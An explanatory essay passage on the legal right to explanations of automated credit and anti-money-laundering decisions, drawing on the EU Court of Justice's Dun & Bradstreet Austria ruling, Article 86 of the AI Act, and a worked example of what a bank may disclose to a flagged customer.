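*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU Court of Justice, concerned a woman identified as CK. A mobile phone company refused her a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and refused to say more, citing trade secrets.

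An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that CK could check whether the company had treated her consistently.

The EU Court of Justice, by contrast, held that CK could require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because it isn't concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, but this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, is the most useful to a launderer.

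The difference between the two cases is justified. A credit applicant who learns that a smaller debt would have led to approval can pay off some of the debt, which also makes the loan safer, but a launderer who learns to avoid round amounts still launders just as much money. Secrecy about credit scores mostly protects the lender's business, while secrecy about alerts also protects a criminal investigation.

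Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, whose 2024 text accompanies Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, gives credit applicants another right. People can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system, for most of the systems listed in the Act, including decisions that a person made with the system's help. The decision must significantly affect the person asking, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it.

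Article 86 doesn't entitle K to an explanation of the alert, because the list includes creditworthiness but not money-laundering detection. But if the lending department used K's money-laundering score to refuse a loan, the bank could owe K an explanation that it wasn't allowed to give. This is another reason for the model's documentation to rule out its use in credit decisions. From July 2027, the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will also prohibit banks from processing personal data under it for commercial purposes.

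### Substitutes for telling K

When K can't see the reasons, K can ask the data protection authority to check them. The recitals of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation provide for this, and they allow the authority to tell K that it has made the necessary checks and whether the processing was lawful. The authority has the power to obtain all the personal data and other information it needs from the bank, so it could discover that the bank had recorded a deposit twice. But it examines whether the bank handled K's data lawfully, and a bank can handle data lawfully and still suspect the wrong person.

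A court can also examine the material in confidence. In CK's case, the EU Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrets must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the EU court did not accept this general exclusion.

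This procedure needs adapting for suspected money laundering. In ordinary trade secret cases, EU law requires at least one person from each side to have access to the confidential documents, but showing K the report would defeat the purpose of hiding it. A judge who reads the file without K hears only the bank's interpretation. The court could appoint an independent expert to question that interpretation, as the court in Vienna did for the credit score.

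Disputes over what a company must disclose can also take years. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK enough information. More than five years later, the EU Court of Justice was still deciding what the company had to provide.

A published description is quicker, and every customer can read it. bunq's *Anti-Money Laundering Policy* (2023) has sections on risk classification, transaction monitoring and the source of customers' funds. This kind of description can prepare customers for questions a bank may ask. It can't reveal a mistake in one person's file, so it doesn't replace an independent check.

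### People who can't contest the reasons

Each month, investigators find an acceptable explanation for the customer's behaviour in 1,700 of the example model's alerts. These customers may know things the bank doesn't, but they can't correct the reasons for an alert if they can't see them. K would quickly notice that a cashier had entered a €1,500 deposit twice, while an investigator might never find out.

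The usual reply is that K can dispute the facts without knowing how the model used them. The bank can list the deposits, ask where the money came from and correct any mistake K points out. This often works, but it fails when the bank doesn't ask about the fact that matters. If the bank has confused K with a criminal of the same name, K could send sales records for months without removing the suspicion.

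Disclosure would also do little about unfairness between groups, because customers born abroad couldn't tell from their own explanations that needless investigations are more common in their group.

Secrecy's harm to honest customers is also hard to weigh against its benefit, because nobody knows how large the benefit is. Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026) records questions from members of the Dutch lower house about a Court of Audit report whose title translates as "Large consequences, unknown yield". VVD members were concerned that banks and others file hundreds of thousands of reports without a clear picture of what these achieve, while honest people bear the burden of the checks.

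The objection is weak for an alert that an investigator closes without contacting the customer, but much stronger when the bank blocks or closes an account. In *Uitspraak 2025 0043* (2025), the Dutch financial complaints body Kifid considered an account that bunq had closed after about five weeks, citing "unusual activities and discrepancies". Kifid rejected bunq's argument that its duty of secrecy ruled out any explanation, but accepted that the investigation itself could remain confidential. Although the advice was non-binding, a sensible rule for K's bank is to disclose more of the underlying facts the more a decision harms the customer.

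### What K's bank may tell each person

For K's case, the bank could divide the information like this:

| Information | Investigator | Supervisor | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| K's payments and declared turnover | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cash deposits as the main reason for the alert | Yes | Yes | No, but the bank can ask about the deposits |
| Effect of the round amounts | Yes | Yes | No, because K could avoid them in future |
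| Share of similar alerts that led to a report | After recording a first view | Yes | No |
| Alert threshold and model design | Only what the work instructions require | Yes | Only a general description |
| Report to the Financial Intelligence Unit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for closing K's account, if the bank does so | Yes | Yes | Yes, without mentioning the report |

The supervisor needs the full record to check the bank, and none of the reasons for secrecy justifies giving it less. The investigator needs everything that bears on K's case. K's account manager, who talks to K regularly and could accidentally reveal something, doesn't need to know about the report.

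Before deciding whether to report K, the investigator could write:

> You paid in €46,200 in cash between January and March. We have attached a list of the deposits. Please tell us whether anything on it is wrong, where the money came from, and what your sales were in the same period.

K can tell from this that the bank is interested in the cash. The bank can't avoid revealing that if it wants an answer, but the message doesn't mention the alert, the round amounts or a possible report. The list also gives K a chance to point out the duplicate deposit.

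If the bank later closes the account, it could explain that K's cash deposits were about three times the declared turnover and that K's records didn't account for the difference. K can dispute both statements. The bank shouldn't call the closure routine, because that would be false and would leave K with nothing to challenge.

The bank also has to answer access requests consistently. If it gave the 1,700 cleared customers a full explanation and told the 300 reported customers that it couldn't comment, K could find out about the report just by asking. Both groups should therefore receive their own data, the general description, the same statement that the bank doesn't discuss individual monitoring results, and instructions for asking the data protection authority to check.
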